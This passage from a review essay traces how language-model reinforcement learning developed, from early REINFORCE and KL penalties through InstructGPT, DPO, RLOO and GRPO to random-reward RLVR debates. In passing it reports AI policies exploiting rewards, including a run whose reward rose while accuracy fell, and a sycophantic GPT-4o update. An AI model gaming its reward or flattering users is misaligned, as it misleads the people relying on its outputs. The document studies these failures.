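In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. It completed 54.6% of the problems word for word, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On a newer benchmark, neither model completed any, so Qwen had almost certainly seen many of the MATH-500 problems during pretraining.

They then generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have memorised. Correct rewards steadily improved Qwen's accuracy, random rewards gave no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers quickly reduced it.

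A low starting score can also make the gain from training look larger. Wu and colleagues found that the official chat template, which formats a question as a dialogue, lowered the untrained Qwen model's accuracy, so part of the apparent gain was recovery from a poor prompt. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu similarly argue that several papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, understated their starting scores. In *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up by the original team, using meaningless placeholder text as a prompt raised Qwen's performance by 19.4% without training.

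In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for memorisation inside the model. After training with incorrect rewards, Qwen's perplexity on MATH-500 answers fell while its perplexity on the full text rose. In Llama, both rose. The researchers located the retrieval of stored answers in layers 18 to 20, and could strengthen or weaken the effect by scaling particular neurons.

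However, they had labelled a question as leaked if the model answered it incorrectly before training and correctly afterwards. This assumes that such improvements come from memory, so the neuron experiments alone can't rule out other causes. On an uncontaminated benchmark, they found a small gain on the same questions with correct, incorrect and random rewards, and attributed it to better formatting or existing ability.

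### Does prior ability explain it?

Chen and colleagues proposed that strong models benefit because a random reward misleads them less. If a group of G answers contains n correct ones, the expected loss compared with correct rewards is

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{loss}]=\frac{n(G-n)}{G}$$

For 16 answers, the loss is 4 when 8 are correct and 1.75 when either 14 or 2 are correct. Because the loss is the same for 14 and 2, the formula doesn't explain why weak models fail to benefit. It also doesn't show where a gain comes from, since it measures only how much useful signal is missing.

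Random rewards improved a Llama model trained on a stronger model's output, but produced no similar gain in a smaller Qwen model. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) also reports gains from uninformative rewards for Llama on two logic tasks, where the model almost never used code. So the effect is not limited to Qwen models or to answers that use Python.

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, tested prior ability more directly by training OLMo-2 from checkpoints saved at different stages. They used newly generated arithmetic problems, so memorised answers could not explain a gain. Neither correct nor random rewards helped checkpoints from early in pretraining. For checkpoints from the end of pretraining, correct rewards raised accuracy by an average of 79.5 points and random rewards by 4.3. Random rewards raised it by an average of 26.8 points for checkpoints from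 soon after the model moved on to more carefully chosen, task-focused data.

They also trained two neighbouring checkpoints on the same answers with the same coin tosses. The later checkpoint gained 13.7 points on average and the earlier one 2.9. With a different set of answers, the gains were 4.5 and 0.6. The quality of the answers can't explain the difference between the checkpoints, because both received the same ones.

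The effect varied widely. The 26.8-point average came mainly from four of eight runs, and across 12 later checkpoints the average ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points. Mao and colleagues often report the best run, but the averages are a fairer measure because choosing the best run requires the correct answers, which random rewards were meant to exclude.

Memorisation probably explains much of Qwen's gain on MATH-500, but Mao and colleagues' results show that gains can occur without it. Gupta and Joshi regard the dispute as open because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings.

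### Entropy collapse in RLVR

During RLVR, a policy's entropy often falls early, so its answers to a question become nearly identical. This is called entropy collapse. It can stall GRPO, because answers that all earn the same reward produce no update. An approximation by Cui and colleagues (2025) describes how one update changes the entropy:

$$\Delta H\approx-\mathrm{Cov}\big(\log\pi(y),A(y)\big)$$

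A is the reward after GRPO subtracts the group average and rescales the result. If the policy's likely answers are also correct, the covariance is positive and entropy falls. Under random rewards the covariance is zero, so smaller effects determine whether entropy rises or falls. Chen and colleagues calculated that, with two possible outputs and no clipping, average entropy falls if the likelier output has a probability below about 0.82 and rises if it is higher. The same threshold applies to REINFORCE with a constant reward, so even the peakiness effect can reverse in a distribution that is already very sharp.

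Researchers disagree about whether falling entropy is harmful. DAPO raised the clipping limit to preserve variety, while others reduced entropy on purpose and reported better accuracy. In Chen and colleagues' random-reward experiments, entropy fell with clipping and rose without it, and accuracy could improve either way. On harder problems, lower entropy sometimes meant more confidence in wrong answers. Entropy therefore can't be used to tell whether a policy is learning.

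### How far the parallel with 2019 holds

Shao and colleagues cite Choshen and colleagues as earlier evidence that reinforcement learning brings out what a model already knows. In both studies, an uninformative reward worked only by amplifying outputs that the model was already fairly likely to produce. Replies to the two papers similarly showed that informative rewards helped where the model still had something to learn, on new texts in translation and on newly generated problems in arithmetic.

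The proposed mechanisms for these gains differ. Choshen and colleagues' gain disappeared when they subtracted a baseline, while the 2025 gains occurred under GRPO, which always subtracts one. Peakiness was the leading explanation in 2019, but random rewards can improve accuracy while entropy rises.

The size of the effect also differs. The constant reward reproduced nearly all of a BLEU gain of only 0.42 points. Random rewards produced a large gain on MATH-500, but 7.7 points less than correct rewards did. The 2019 result therefore gave researchers a reason to test an uninformative reward, but they could not have predicted the 2025 findings from it. *Spurious Rewards* recommends such tests as a standard control.

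### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

A language model gives nearly every possible text some probability, so strictly, training can only change how likely a solution is. To test whether training lets a model find solutions in practice that the original model would almost never find, researchers measure pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is right.

Suppose a model solves one problem 20% of the time and another 1% of the time, and training raises the first rate to 90% and lowers the second to 0%. Average accuracy rises from 10.5% to 45%. But with 256 samples per problem, the original model solves 96% of the problems on average, while the trained one solves only the first.

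*Limits of Generalization in RLVR* (2025) describes this pattern, in which gains come largely from reweighting existing solutions and the range of solvable problems can shrink at larger sample sizes. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) argues instead that rewarding right answers also teaches sound reasoning, and that the original model sometimes reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning. If so, pass@k overstates what the original model can do. Wu and colleagues also report that correct rewards took Qwen beyond its original performance ceiling on new arithmetic problems. They estimated this ceiling with pass@16, so more samples might have raised it.

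The 2026 evidence is mixed. *LUMOS* (2026) finds that RLVR clearly beats supervised fine-tuning in mathematics but not consistently in programming, where fine-tuning is sometimes better even with many samples. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) finds that training changed the final output distribution but not the model's internal representations of arithmetic errors. This result supports the view that RLVR brings out existing abilities, though only for one kind of task.

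A model's starting accuracy is a poor guide to what it can learn. In Mao and colleagues' experiments, two OLMo-2 checkpoints both started at 3.5%, but with correct rewards, one reached 8.5% in its best run and the other reached 55%. The gains depended heavily on what pretraining had prepared the models to learn, which the starting score did not show. Shao and colleagues claim that RLVR adds no new reasoning abilities, but they limit this claim to the amounts of computation used in open-source training. It may not hold for the much longer training runs at AI companies.

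## How the early methods became today's training pipelines

In 2022, one paper from OpenAI and one from Anthropic extended RLHF from single tasks to training general assistants. Most later changes replaced one part of that training process, sometimes with a method much like an older one.

### InstructGPT's three stages

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, say that they follow Ziegler and colleagues and Stiennon and colleagues. Most of their prompts came from OpenAI's customers, and more than half asked for open-ended writing or brainstorming. About 40 contractors supplied the human data for three stages:

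1. **Supervised fine-tuning.** The contractors wrote example answers to about 13,000 prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them.
2. **Reward model.** For 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked between four and nine answers. A ranking of nine answers gives 36 pairs. A reward model with 6 billion weights learned to predict the winner of each pair.
3. **Reinforcement learning.** PPO trained the fine-tuned model on 31,000 prompts to raise the reward minus a KL penalty.

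The contractors preferred answers from a tuned model with 1.3 billion weights to answers from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When the two models were the same size, they preferred the tuned model's answers 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples of following instructions. GPT-3 had learned to continue web text and often didn't attempt the task, so the preference doesn't show that the smaller model knew more. The preference also held on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3, and among contractors who had produced no training data.

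When an answer was supposed to use only the text supplied, the tuned models invented facts 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. But the tuned models sometimes hedged on simple questions. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that this was partly because they had told contractors to reward humility.

The recipe spread partly because it took little computation. Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning of the largest model took less than 2% of the computation used to pretrain GPT-3.

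### Lost benchmark scores and the pretraining term

Reward training lowered scores on two reading-comprehension benchmarks (SQuAD and DROP), on HellaSwag, which tests the choice of a plausible continuation, and on French-to-English translation. The team called this an "alignment tax" and added a likelihood term to limit it:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\rho(y\mid x)}\right]+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\text{pretraining}}[\log\pi(z)]$$

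The reference model ρ is the supervised model, and z is text from the pretraining data. With this term, the model regained most of the lost performance and beat GPT-3 on HellaSwag, but still scored lower on the other three tasks. Contractors liked its answers about as much as before.

Raising the KL coefficient worked less well, probably because the penalty applies only to answers to the training prompts, few of which tested skills such as translation. Google and Paulus et al. had also mixed a likelihood term with their rewards. The InstructGPT paper introduces its likelihood term without citing them, so the only established link is that the methods are similar.

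### Anthropic's weekly retraining

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, cite Stiennon and colleagues for the training method they used. They added a roughly weekly cycle in which they trained the best policy they could, collected comparisons of its answers, added these to the older data, and trained a new reward model and policy. Because reward training reduces the variety of a policy's answers, they showed crowdworkers several versions of the policy at once.

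To check whether the fresh data helped, Bai and colleagues trained two policies with 52 billion weights on equal amounts of data. One used about 44,000 comparisons, mostly of answers by early models. The other used a mixture drawn equally from early models, best-of-n selections and the weekly policies. Crowdworkers preferred the policy trained on the mixture. Ziegler and colleagues had already recommended collecting fresh labels in batches, but Bai and colleagues did not credit that advice when they proposed their cycle.

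The crowdworkers who collected the safety data tried to provoke harmful answers and picked the more harmful of two, so the data showed what to avoid but not how to answer a harmful request well. Early policies recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Training on a larger share of ordinary requests partly fixed this.

Small models lost benchmark accuracy after reward training, while those with 13 and 52 billion weights gained on nearly every test without a pretraining term in the training objective. On HellaSwag, the gain contradicts OpenAI's result for a still larger model, so size alone can't explain which models lose accuracy.

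Anthropic used a KL coefficient of 0.001. The divergence was below 100 nats, so the KL penalty was below 0.1, and a reward difference of 0.1 moves a predicted preference only from 50% to 52.5%. Bai and colleagues wrote that the penalty "might actually be wholly unnecessary". Three years later, many developers of reasoning models dropped it.

### DPO: the policy as its own reward model

PPO can require four networks in memory: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and a value network, which predicts the reward from unfinished text. DPO needs only the first two. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the known formula for the reward in terms of the best policy, which is β log(π/ρ) plus β log Z(x). Nobody can compute Z(x), a sum over every possible text, but it is the same for two answers to the same prompt. The Bradley–Terry model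 uses only the difference between their rewards, so Z(x) cancels:

$$P(A\succ B)=\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(A\mid x)}{\rho(A\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(B\mid x)}{\rho(B\mid x)}\right),\qquad \sigma(u)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

Training uses the usual loss for a reward model, with the policy's own probabilities supplying the scores, and requires no sampling.

Suppose people prefer A to B 75% of the time and β is 0.1. The two logarithms must differ by 10 × log 3, so training must raise A's probability relative to B's by a factor of 3¹⁰, or 59,049. If A is 100 tokens long, raising each of its tokens' probability by about 12% is enough.

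On the Reddit summarisation task, GPT-4 rated DPO's summaries above the human references about 61% of the time and PPO's 57%. In a direct comparison, people chose DPO's summaries over PPO's 58% of the time. On a sentiment task, DPO also earned more reward than PPO at every KL divergence, even when PPO was trained on the true reward. Both methods have the same optimum, so the differences must come from how close each training run got to it, and a better-tuned PPO might have done better.

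Rafailov and colleagues explicitly build on the early methods, citing *Sequence Tutor* for the objective and Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues, among others, for its solution. They also cite Ranzato and colleagues, Paulus and colleagues, and Wu and Hu as earlier examples of reinforcement learning on text.

### The return of REINFORCE

In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) kept reinforcement learning but argued that PPO was needlessly complicated. They cite Ranzato and colleagues among the evidence that REINFORCE is too noisy for text, but point out that those experiments began with weak models. After the first token, their fine-tuned model put about 60% of the probability on a single token and more than 90% on the top 16, out of a vocabulary of 32,000, so sampling from it produces much less noise.

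Their experiments supported this. PPO's clipping affected less than 5% of the loss on average, and removing it slightly improved performance. PPO also has a setting that reduces noise but adds bias, and the reward was highest when they turned it off.

They recommended a variant called REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), which Kool and colleagues had proposed in 2019. It samples k answers to a prompt, and the baseline for each answer is the average reward of the other k − 1. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred each method's answers to the reference answers.

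| Method | Reddit summaries | Dialogue, Pythia model | Dialogue, Llama model |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% |
| DPO | 66.6% | 39.0% | 61.9% |
| REINFORCE, average past reward as baseline | 70.7% | 37.9% | 55.3% |
| Fine-tuning on the best of 4 samples | 73.2% | 42.1% | 63.3% |
| RLOO, 4 samples | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% |

Plain REINFORCE beat PPO in all three settings but lost to DPO on dialogue. RLOO beat every other method in the table. The gap to PPO on dialogue is probably exaggerated. PPO's replies with the Llama model averaged only 16.5 tokens, compared with 47.2 for plain REINFORCE, which suggests that PPO was poorly trained in that run. The study also used no human judges.

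Ahmadian and colleagues cite Williams for REINFORCE. They cite Nguyen and colleagues, as well as Kreutzer's translation work, for treating a whole text as a single action. Kreutzer also co-wrote the Ahmadian paper, so at least one researcher brought experience from the earlier work to it.

### GRPO and the older baselines

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO as a cheaper form of PPO without the value network. According to *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025), a value network is hard to train when only the last token gets a reward. For a group of answers to the same prompt, GRPO replaces each reward with

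$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{s}$$

Here r̄ is the group's average reward and s is the standard deviation of its rewards.

Self-critical training, by contrast, compares each sample with the model's greedy answer. Suppose a model samples four answers to a mathematics problem, and only one is correct and earns a reward of 1. The methods multiply the updates by these amounts:

| Method | Correct answer | Each wrong answer |
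|---|---|---|
| Self-critical, greedy answer wrong | +1 | 0 |
| Self-critical, greedy answer correct | 0 | −1 |
| RLOO | +1 | −0.33 |
| GRPO | +1.73 | −0.58 |

In self-critical training, the model learns nothing from the correct sample if the greedy answer was also correct. The group methods use all four answers, and their multipliers here differ only by a constant factor. Across problems, however, GRPO's division by the standard deviation changes how much weight each problem gets. If only one answer in 16 is correct, that answer's multiplier rises to 3.87 in GRPO but remains 1 in RLOO.

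In 2016, Google's translation team had subtracted the average reward of 15 samples from each sample's reward. GRPO uses the same kind of baseline but also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. These similarities don't establish that DeepSeek took the idea from either source, since it presented GRPO as a change to PPO. *Back to Basics* does not cite Rennie and colleagues' paper on self-critical training. A later analysis, *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026), cites both Williams and *Back to Basics*.

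Papers that use GRPO now differ on whether to include the KL penalty. Of two papers from May 2026, *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* includes the penalty in its objective, while *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* leaves it out.

### Computed rewards and AI judges

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) brought back rewards that a program can compute, like the earlier BLEU and ROUGE rewards. The usual reward is 1 if the final answer is equivalent to the reference answer and 0 otherwise. Unlike BLEU, which scored wording, this reward does not depend on how the model words its reasoning.

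Some recent rewards are closer to the old metrics. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) describes SWE-RL, which trained a model to fix software by rewarding code changes similar to those programmers had made. The model solved 41.0% of the problems in a human-verified benchmark, a leading result at the time for a model of its size. Like BLEU, such a reward can undervalue a correct answer that differs from the reference. The methods are similar, but the survey doesn't trace SWE-RL's reward to translation research.

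Many requests have no answer that a program can check, so developers also use language models as judges. In an early example, *Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic used AI feedback to make a helpful assistant harmless. Rafailov and colleagues describe this approach as having a language model generate comparisons, with humans guiding it only through a written rubric. *Constitutional AI* built on Anthropic's earlier assistant and still used human judgements of helpfulness. Newer rubric rewards are also learned, so a policy may be able to exploit them.

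### From control codes to text labelled with its reward

A developer can also show the model the reward instead of training it to raise the reward. In 2019, Keskar and colleagues at Salesforce trained a language model, CTRL, on texts that each began with a control code naming a domain or style. A user could then request that kind of text by starting the prompt with its code.

*Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023) does the same with a reward. A scorer rates each sentence or line of the training documents. The program puts a "good" marker before each segment whose score reaches a threshold and a "bad" marker before the rest. The model trains on everything with the ordinary likelihood loss. To generate text, the developer starts with the "good" marker. Unlike filtering, this method keeps the bad segments, so the model can still learn grammar and facts from them.

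Training with markers causes some loss of general ability. Korbak's thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), attributes this to ordinary text having no markers and therefore looking unfamiliar to the model. Leaving some training sentences unmarked probably reduces the problem. Adding the markers only during fine-tuning caused a notable drop in performance over the first 100 million tokens. The method clearly shares CTRL's mechanism, but this is weaker evidence of influence than DPO's explicit citations. InstructGPT's survey of earlier work cites CTRL, PPLM and GeDi, but its training uses none of them.

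### A typical pipeline in 2026

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), an open handbook, describes three stages after pretraining: supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning against a learned judge, and reinforcement learning with rewards computed by a program. Lambert divides the process in much the same way. Yang teaches that almost all open models now use DPO for the second stage. The third stage usually uses GRPO or one of its variants, such as DAPO.

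Ranzato and colleagues found in 2015 that reinforcement learning needs a starting model that sometimes succeeds. Verma therefore recommends getting supervised fine-tuning right first, then giving partial credit if the reward stays at zero. When a policy exploits a combination of rewards, the handbook's remedy is to make the other rewards depend on a correct answer. In one run described in the handbook, the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

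Some developers add on-policy distillation, in which a small model writes an answer and a larger one supplies target probabilities for each token. The small model trains on its own text, as in Data as Demonstrator, but here the larger model's targets fit what it has written. Verma cites a report by the Qwen team that the method reached a leading mathematics score with about a tenth of the computation of reinforcement learning.

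Verma's runs used one or a few graphics processors, so they are a better guide to small projects than to the largest models. Companies report more mixing of training stages. DeepSeek fine-tuned R1 on readable reasoning before rewarding correct answers, and OpenAI said in 2025 that it used many rewards together for ChatGPT. Yang notes that OpenAI and similar companies keep much of their data and training settings secret, so outsiders know how much each method is used only for open models.

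### What became of each component

The dates in the second column are the earliest in the experiments covered here, and older examples may exist.

| Component | Early use on language | Present form | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood training before reward training | Ranzato and colleagues, 2015 | Supervised fine-tuning on instructions and reasoning | Examples cover many tasks, and models write some of them |
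| REINFORCE with a baseline | Ranzato and colleagues, 2015 | RLOO and GRPO | Training starts from a strong model, and groups of samples replace a learned baseline |
| Computed reward | BLEU and ROUGE, 2015 | Answer checkers and program tests | The reward usually depends on the result instead of the wording |
| Likelihood term during reward training | Google's translation system, 2016 | Pretraining term, as in InstructGPT | The text comes from general pretraining data instead of the task |
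| Reward model fitted to human judgements | Translation, 2018 | Reward models, DPO, and AI judges with rubrics | The policy can supply the scores itself, and AI can supply the labels |
| KL penalty | Dialogue, 2019 | Part of DPO's loss; optional in GRPO | Many developers weaken or omit it when a program checks the answer |
| Fresh labels on the policy's texts | Ziegler and colleagues, 2019 | New comparisons between training rounds | Collection happens in batches, with a new policy each round |
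| Control codes | CTRL, 2019 | Markers for good and bad text | A reward determines the label |
| Best-of-n | Reranking, by 2019 | Selection of answers, including examples for fine-tuning | Training on the selected texts avoids repeated sampling in use |

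## Which lessons were forgotten

Researchers announced several findings after 2022 that resemble results from before it, such as gains from random rewards and the success of plain REINFORCE. This invites the claim that the field forgot what it had learned. For any particular lesson, the claim has four premises:

1. Researchers had good evidence for the lesson before 2022.
2. The lesson applies to current systems.
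3. Later researchers or developers went against it.
4. They did so because they didn't know the lesson, and not because they had considered it and chosen otherwise.

The fourth premise is the hardest to establish because researchers rarely write down what they didn't know. It helps to distinguish four outcomes. A lesson is kept if later researchers follow it. It is dropped on purpose if researchers who know it give a reason for not following it. It is rediscovered without credit if later researchers reach the same conclusion without citing the earlier work. It is ignored if later researchers neither follow it nor give a reason.

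| Lesson | Verdict |
|---|---|
| A metric becomes less reliable when training optimises it | Kept |
| Stay near the original model | Kept for many learned rewards, often dropped on purpose for computed ones |
| Refresh reward data from the current policy | Kept in some company pipelines, dropped on purpose elsewhere because of cost |
| Don't evaluate only with the raters who trained the reward | Kept in the main papers, ignored in one major release |
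| Check gains against an uninformative reward | Largely ignored until 2025 |
| Simple policy gradients can suffice | Rediscovered, with partial credit |

### Optimised metrics

By 2020 there was strong evidence for the lesson that optimising a reward too heavily can make a model's output worse. Paulus and colleagues had shown that a ROUGE reward could ruin readability. Stiennon and colleagues cited that result when they found that their own learned reward also failed under heavy optimisation, and they noted similar behaviour in robotics.

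Researchers remembered the lesson about overoptimisation even when they changed the method. In the paper that introduced DPO, Rafailov and colleagues asked whether a slight drop in their model's performance was overoptimisation. A follow-up in 2024 found that DPO does overoptimise. By 2026, Wang and colleagues introduced their method with Goodhart's law and Gao's rising and falling curve as the accepted description of the problem.

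### Independent evaluation

The labelers used by Ziegler and colleagues preferred summaries copied from the source text to summaries written by people, and the same kind of labelers then judged the trained policy. Stiennon and colleagues wrote that labelers considered the resulting summaries good, but that they were "fairly low-quality according to the researchers". Stiennon and colleagues therefore compared labelers' choices with researchers' choices throughout their own project.

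The researchers also checked a result that looked suspicious. Their labelers, like those in 2019, preferred the first three sentences of a news article to the human-written summary. When the researchers examined examples themselves, they generally agreed. This makes it somewhat less likely that the 2019 labelers preferred article openings only to save effort.

For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues went further and had outputs rated by contractors who had supplied no training data. These ratings show that the policy had not merely learned the first group's tastes, although people doing the same paid job may share the same standards. Ouyang and colleagues also thank two creators of a truthfulness test for pointing out that its automatic version overstated their models' gains.

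The DPO experiments show why an independent evaluator needs checking too. Rafailov and colleagues used GPT-4 to compare DPO's summaries with PPO's, with two different prompts. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries 47% of the time with a simple prompt, and 54% of the time with a prompt that also asked which summary was more concise. People preferred them 58% of the time. The simple prompt would have reversed the result, because it led GPT-4 to favour longer and more repetitive summaries than people did. The second prompt was closer to the human figures in two of three comparisons, and the team used it for the main results.

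OpenAI clearly ignored the lesson with its sycophantic GPT-4o update in 2025. The user trial before release measured much the same approval as the new reward. This looks more like bad judgement about known evidence than forgetting, since OpenAI's own researchers had described the underlying problem years earlier and some expert testers had given a warning.

### Staying near the original model

*Sequence Tutor* introduced the KL penalty for text-like sequences by 2017, and Ziegler and colleagues saw a sentiment policy produce gibberish without it. Developers have since differed on whether to use it. According to Ackermann and colleagues, the developers of GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 removed the penalty so that the policy could move further from its starting point, while those of Kimi K2 kept it to stabilize training. Wang and colleagues omit the penalty because they change the reward instead, but they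 still measure KL divergence to decide how large a reward error to allow for.

These choices are deliberate. Dropping the penalty when a reliable answer checker provides the reward fits the original lesson, which was about rewards that developers didn't trust. The risk is that developers will also drop the penalty when the reward is easy to fool.

The penalty has been remembered better than its history. In an appendix to their 2026 paper, Ackermann and colleagues write that Stiennon and colleagues introduced it in RLHF in 2020. But Ziegler and colleagues had used it a year earlier, and Stiennon and colleagues credit 2019 dialogue work by Jaques and colleagues when they introduce the penalty. Rafailov and colleagues trace the objective back to *Sequence Tutor*. Ackermann and colleagues study the method in detail, so their error about its origin is a case of lost credit rather than a forgotten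 lesson.

Forgetting a method's history can matter if the reasons for the method are forgotten too. Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for the penalty: it discourages the policy from settling on a single kind of answer, and it keeps the policy's texts similar to those the reward model was trained on. A developer who remembers only the second reason might drop the penalty when using a reliable answer checker, without considering how this will affect the variety of answers.

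### Fresh reward data

The early evidence for collecting fresh comparisons during training was good but limited. They helped in games and summarisation, but not in the style tasks that Ziegler and colleagues tested.

Stiennon and colleagues replaced continuous collection with large batches, which included summaries from the current policy, the initial policy and the human references. This was easier to manage and still gathered comparisons on the current policy's output. The training comparisons still took thousands of hours of labelers' time, and reinforcement learning for the larger model took the equivalent of one graphics processor running for about 320 days. In 2022, Anthropic also collected feedback on its updated models, in a roughly weekly cycle.

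DPO openly departed from the practice of collecting new judgements during training. Rafailov and colleagues wrote that, in practice, one would like to reuse public preference data instead. They recognised that this data might come from a different model, so they first fine-tuned the starting model on the preferred answers. This brings the model closer to the data at the start but doesn't supply judgements of the new texts it later learns to write. Wang and colleagues say that human feedback costs too much to collect while a policy is training. Ackermann and colleagues also mention cost, and cite the 2017 work on games as an example of the practice they avoid.

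Researchers mostly knew they were dropping the lesson that reward models should be retrained on fresh data. The choice may still have been wrong, since fresh data improved Anthropic's policies and DPO overoptimises on fixed data. The lesson doesn't directly apply to RLVR with a fixed answer checker, which has no reward model to retrain, but it does apply when an AI judge replaces the checker.

### Uninformative rewards

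The need to compare a reward with a constant or random one is the lesson that comes closest to having been forgotten. Choshen and colleagues found in 2019 that a constant reward could match a BLEU reward in translation. The main comparisons in the 2020 summarisation paper and the 2023 DPO paper include supervised models and other training methods, but no policy trained on a constant or random reward. When researchers tried random rewards on mathematics problems in 2025, the large gains surprised many people.

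Two facts weaken the case. In 2021, Kiegeland and Kreutzer failed to reproduce the 2019 gain, so an informed reader in 2022 could reasonably have thought the problem was confined to one experimental setup. The later papers also ruled out the simplest version of the problem, in which training only sharpens the model's output distribution. Stiennon and colleagues sampled from every model in their final human evaluations at temperature zero, where sharpening has no effect, so it alone can't explain why people preferred the trained policy's summaries. Rafailov and colleagues compared summarisation methods at temperatures from 0 to 1, which also makes sharpening a less likely explanation.

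Neither precaution covers everything an uninformative reward can do. Training may change which token ranks first, or bring out a habit such as writing code. A control run would have detected such effects. These papers don't explain why they left one out, so it is unclear whether the researchers had never heard of the test or thought it unnecessary. The researchers who revived the test knew of the earlier work, since *Spurious Rewards* cites Choshen and colleagues.

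### Simple policy gradients

It is doubtful that researchers had already learned that plain REINFORCE was enough for a large pretrained model with a learned reward, since nobody had shown this before 2022. Self-critical training had worked well for image captions in 2016, but most experience with text suggested that REINFORCE was noisy and needed careful handling. Stiennon and colleagues used a more complicated setup, in which the value network that predicts rewards had its own weights, because training it together with the policy could partly destroy the pretrained policy early on.

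Ahmadian and colleagues showed this in 2024, and cited Williams, Ranzato and some of the translation work. Ackermann and colleagues note that their version of GRPO, with one update per batch of samples, reduces to REINFORCE with the samples' average reward as the baseline. They cite Williams for REINFORCE but none of the translation or captioning work that had used similar baselines by 2016. REINFORCE itself is therefore credited more consistently than the early work that applied it to language.

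Remembering only that REINFORCE was too noisy for text could have been harmful, because a researcher would then have had little reason to try it again. In 2026, it is easy to list the early findings that proved useful and overlook those that larger models made obsolete.

### What five reference lists show

Citations roughly indicate what researchers knew. Five reference lists were checked by hand for work by four first authors: Ranzato on sequence-level training, Paulus on summarisation, Jaques on KL control, and Choshen on uninformative rewards.

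| Paper | Ranzato | Paulus | Jaques | Choshen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ouyang and colleagues, 2022 | No | No | Yes | No |
| Rafailov and colleagues, 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023 | No | No | No | No |
| Ackermann and colleagues, 2026 | No | No | No | No |

*The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023), the fourth paper, is a history of the ideas behind RLHF. Five papers are too few to establish a trend, and they are not a random sample. The most consistent result is that none of them cites Choshen, which fits the verdict on uninformative rewards.

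A missing citation is weak evidence that researchers didn't know about earlier work. Four people who worked on InstructGPT had also co-written the 2020 summarisation paper, which cites both Ranzato and Paulus, so they presumably still knew those papers two years later.

A mostly recent reference list does not by itself show that older work was forgotten. The 2026 paper by Ackermann and colleagues lists 50 references, of which only six date from before 2020, and none of those six is about training a language model with a reward. But in a growing field, most references would be recent even if nobody forgot anything. If the number of papers published each year doubles every two years, about three quarters of all papers are less than four years old, so someone who cited papers at random would cite mostly recent ones. To show a bias against older work, a study would have to compare the ages of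 the cited papers with the ages of the relevant papers available, and allow for recent papers replacing older ones as the best source for the same point.

### Why credit and caution fade

Some lessons may have been forgotten because separate communities did the early work. Rafailov and colleagues describe RLHF for language models as combining two bodies of research, one on reinforcement learning for text and the other on learning from human preferences. InstructGPT's reference list fits this division. It includes studies of human feedback in translation, dialogue and summarisation, but omits Ranzato and Paulus, who optimised overlap metrics. Whether a paper was cited seems to have depended more on the reward it used than on whether it came from translation or AI safety.

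Lambert and colleagues argue that RLHF joined ideas from philosophy, economics and control theory that had developed separately, and that assumptions from those fields became blind spots. Control theory, for instance, deals with systems that have a clear measure of success, such as using the least energy. Reinforcement learning likewise relies on a stable reward for the same action in the same situation. A reward model reduces all labelers' choices to one score, even though different people want different things and their preferences change, perhaps even while they are labeling examples.

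This would be a subtler kind of forgetting, in which researchers keep a method but forget the conditions under which it made sense. The argument is plausible, but Lambert and colleagues support it with history and open questions and don't trace particular failures to particular assumptions. Their own account also omits part of the history. It goes from a logic textbook of 1662 to the human-feedback papers of 2017 and 2019 without citing any of the four lines of work in the check. They also say that the 2019 reward model covered "general LLM benchmarks", but the labelers had judged two writing styles and two kinds of summary.

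The move from recurrent networks to large pretrained models gave newcomers a reason to skip older papers, because results from a small translation network might not hold for a model that already writes fluently. The early results about REINFORCE didn't hold, but the change in models alone doesn't show which other lessons no longer applied.

All the verdicts are less certain because companies don't publish everything they do. Lambert and colleagues complained in 2023 that companies rarely released their reward models or evaluated them rigorously in public, and that papers on RLHF often left out the learning curves that are standard elsewhere in reinforcement learning. Open reward models and benchmarks such as RewardBench have since helped. But a company may still run a control experiment and never publish it, so "ignored" can only describe the public record. Outsiders may also rediscover what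 a company has found but not published, since they can't cite it.

### Were the early models simply too weak?

Some evidence suggests that the early failures came from weak models, in which case later researchers lost little by forgetting them. REINFORCE became much less noisy once training started from a strong model, and the larger models of 2020 did not copy heavily the way GPT-2's summarisers had.

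Reward models also improve with size. Stiennon and colleagues tested whether theirs scored a summary higher than a version with the people's roles swapped. The model with 1.3 billion weights did so 92.9% of the time, and the one with 6.7 billion did so 97.2%. In general, doubling the size of a reward model raised its accuracy by about 1.8 percentage points, compared with 1.1 for doubling the training data.

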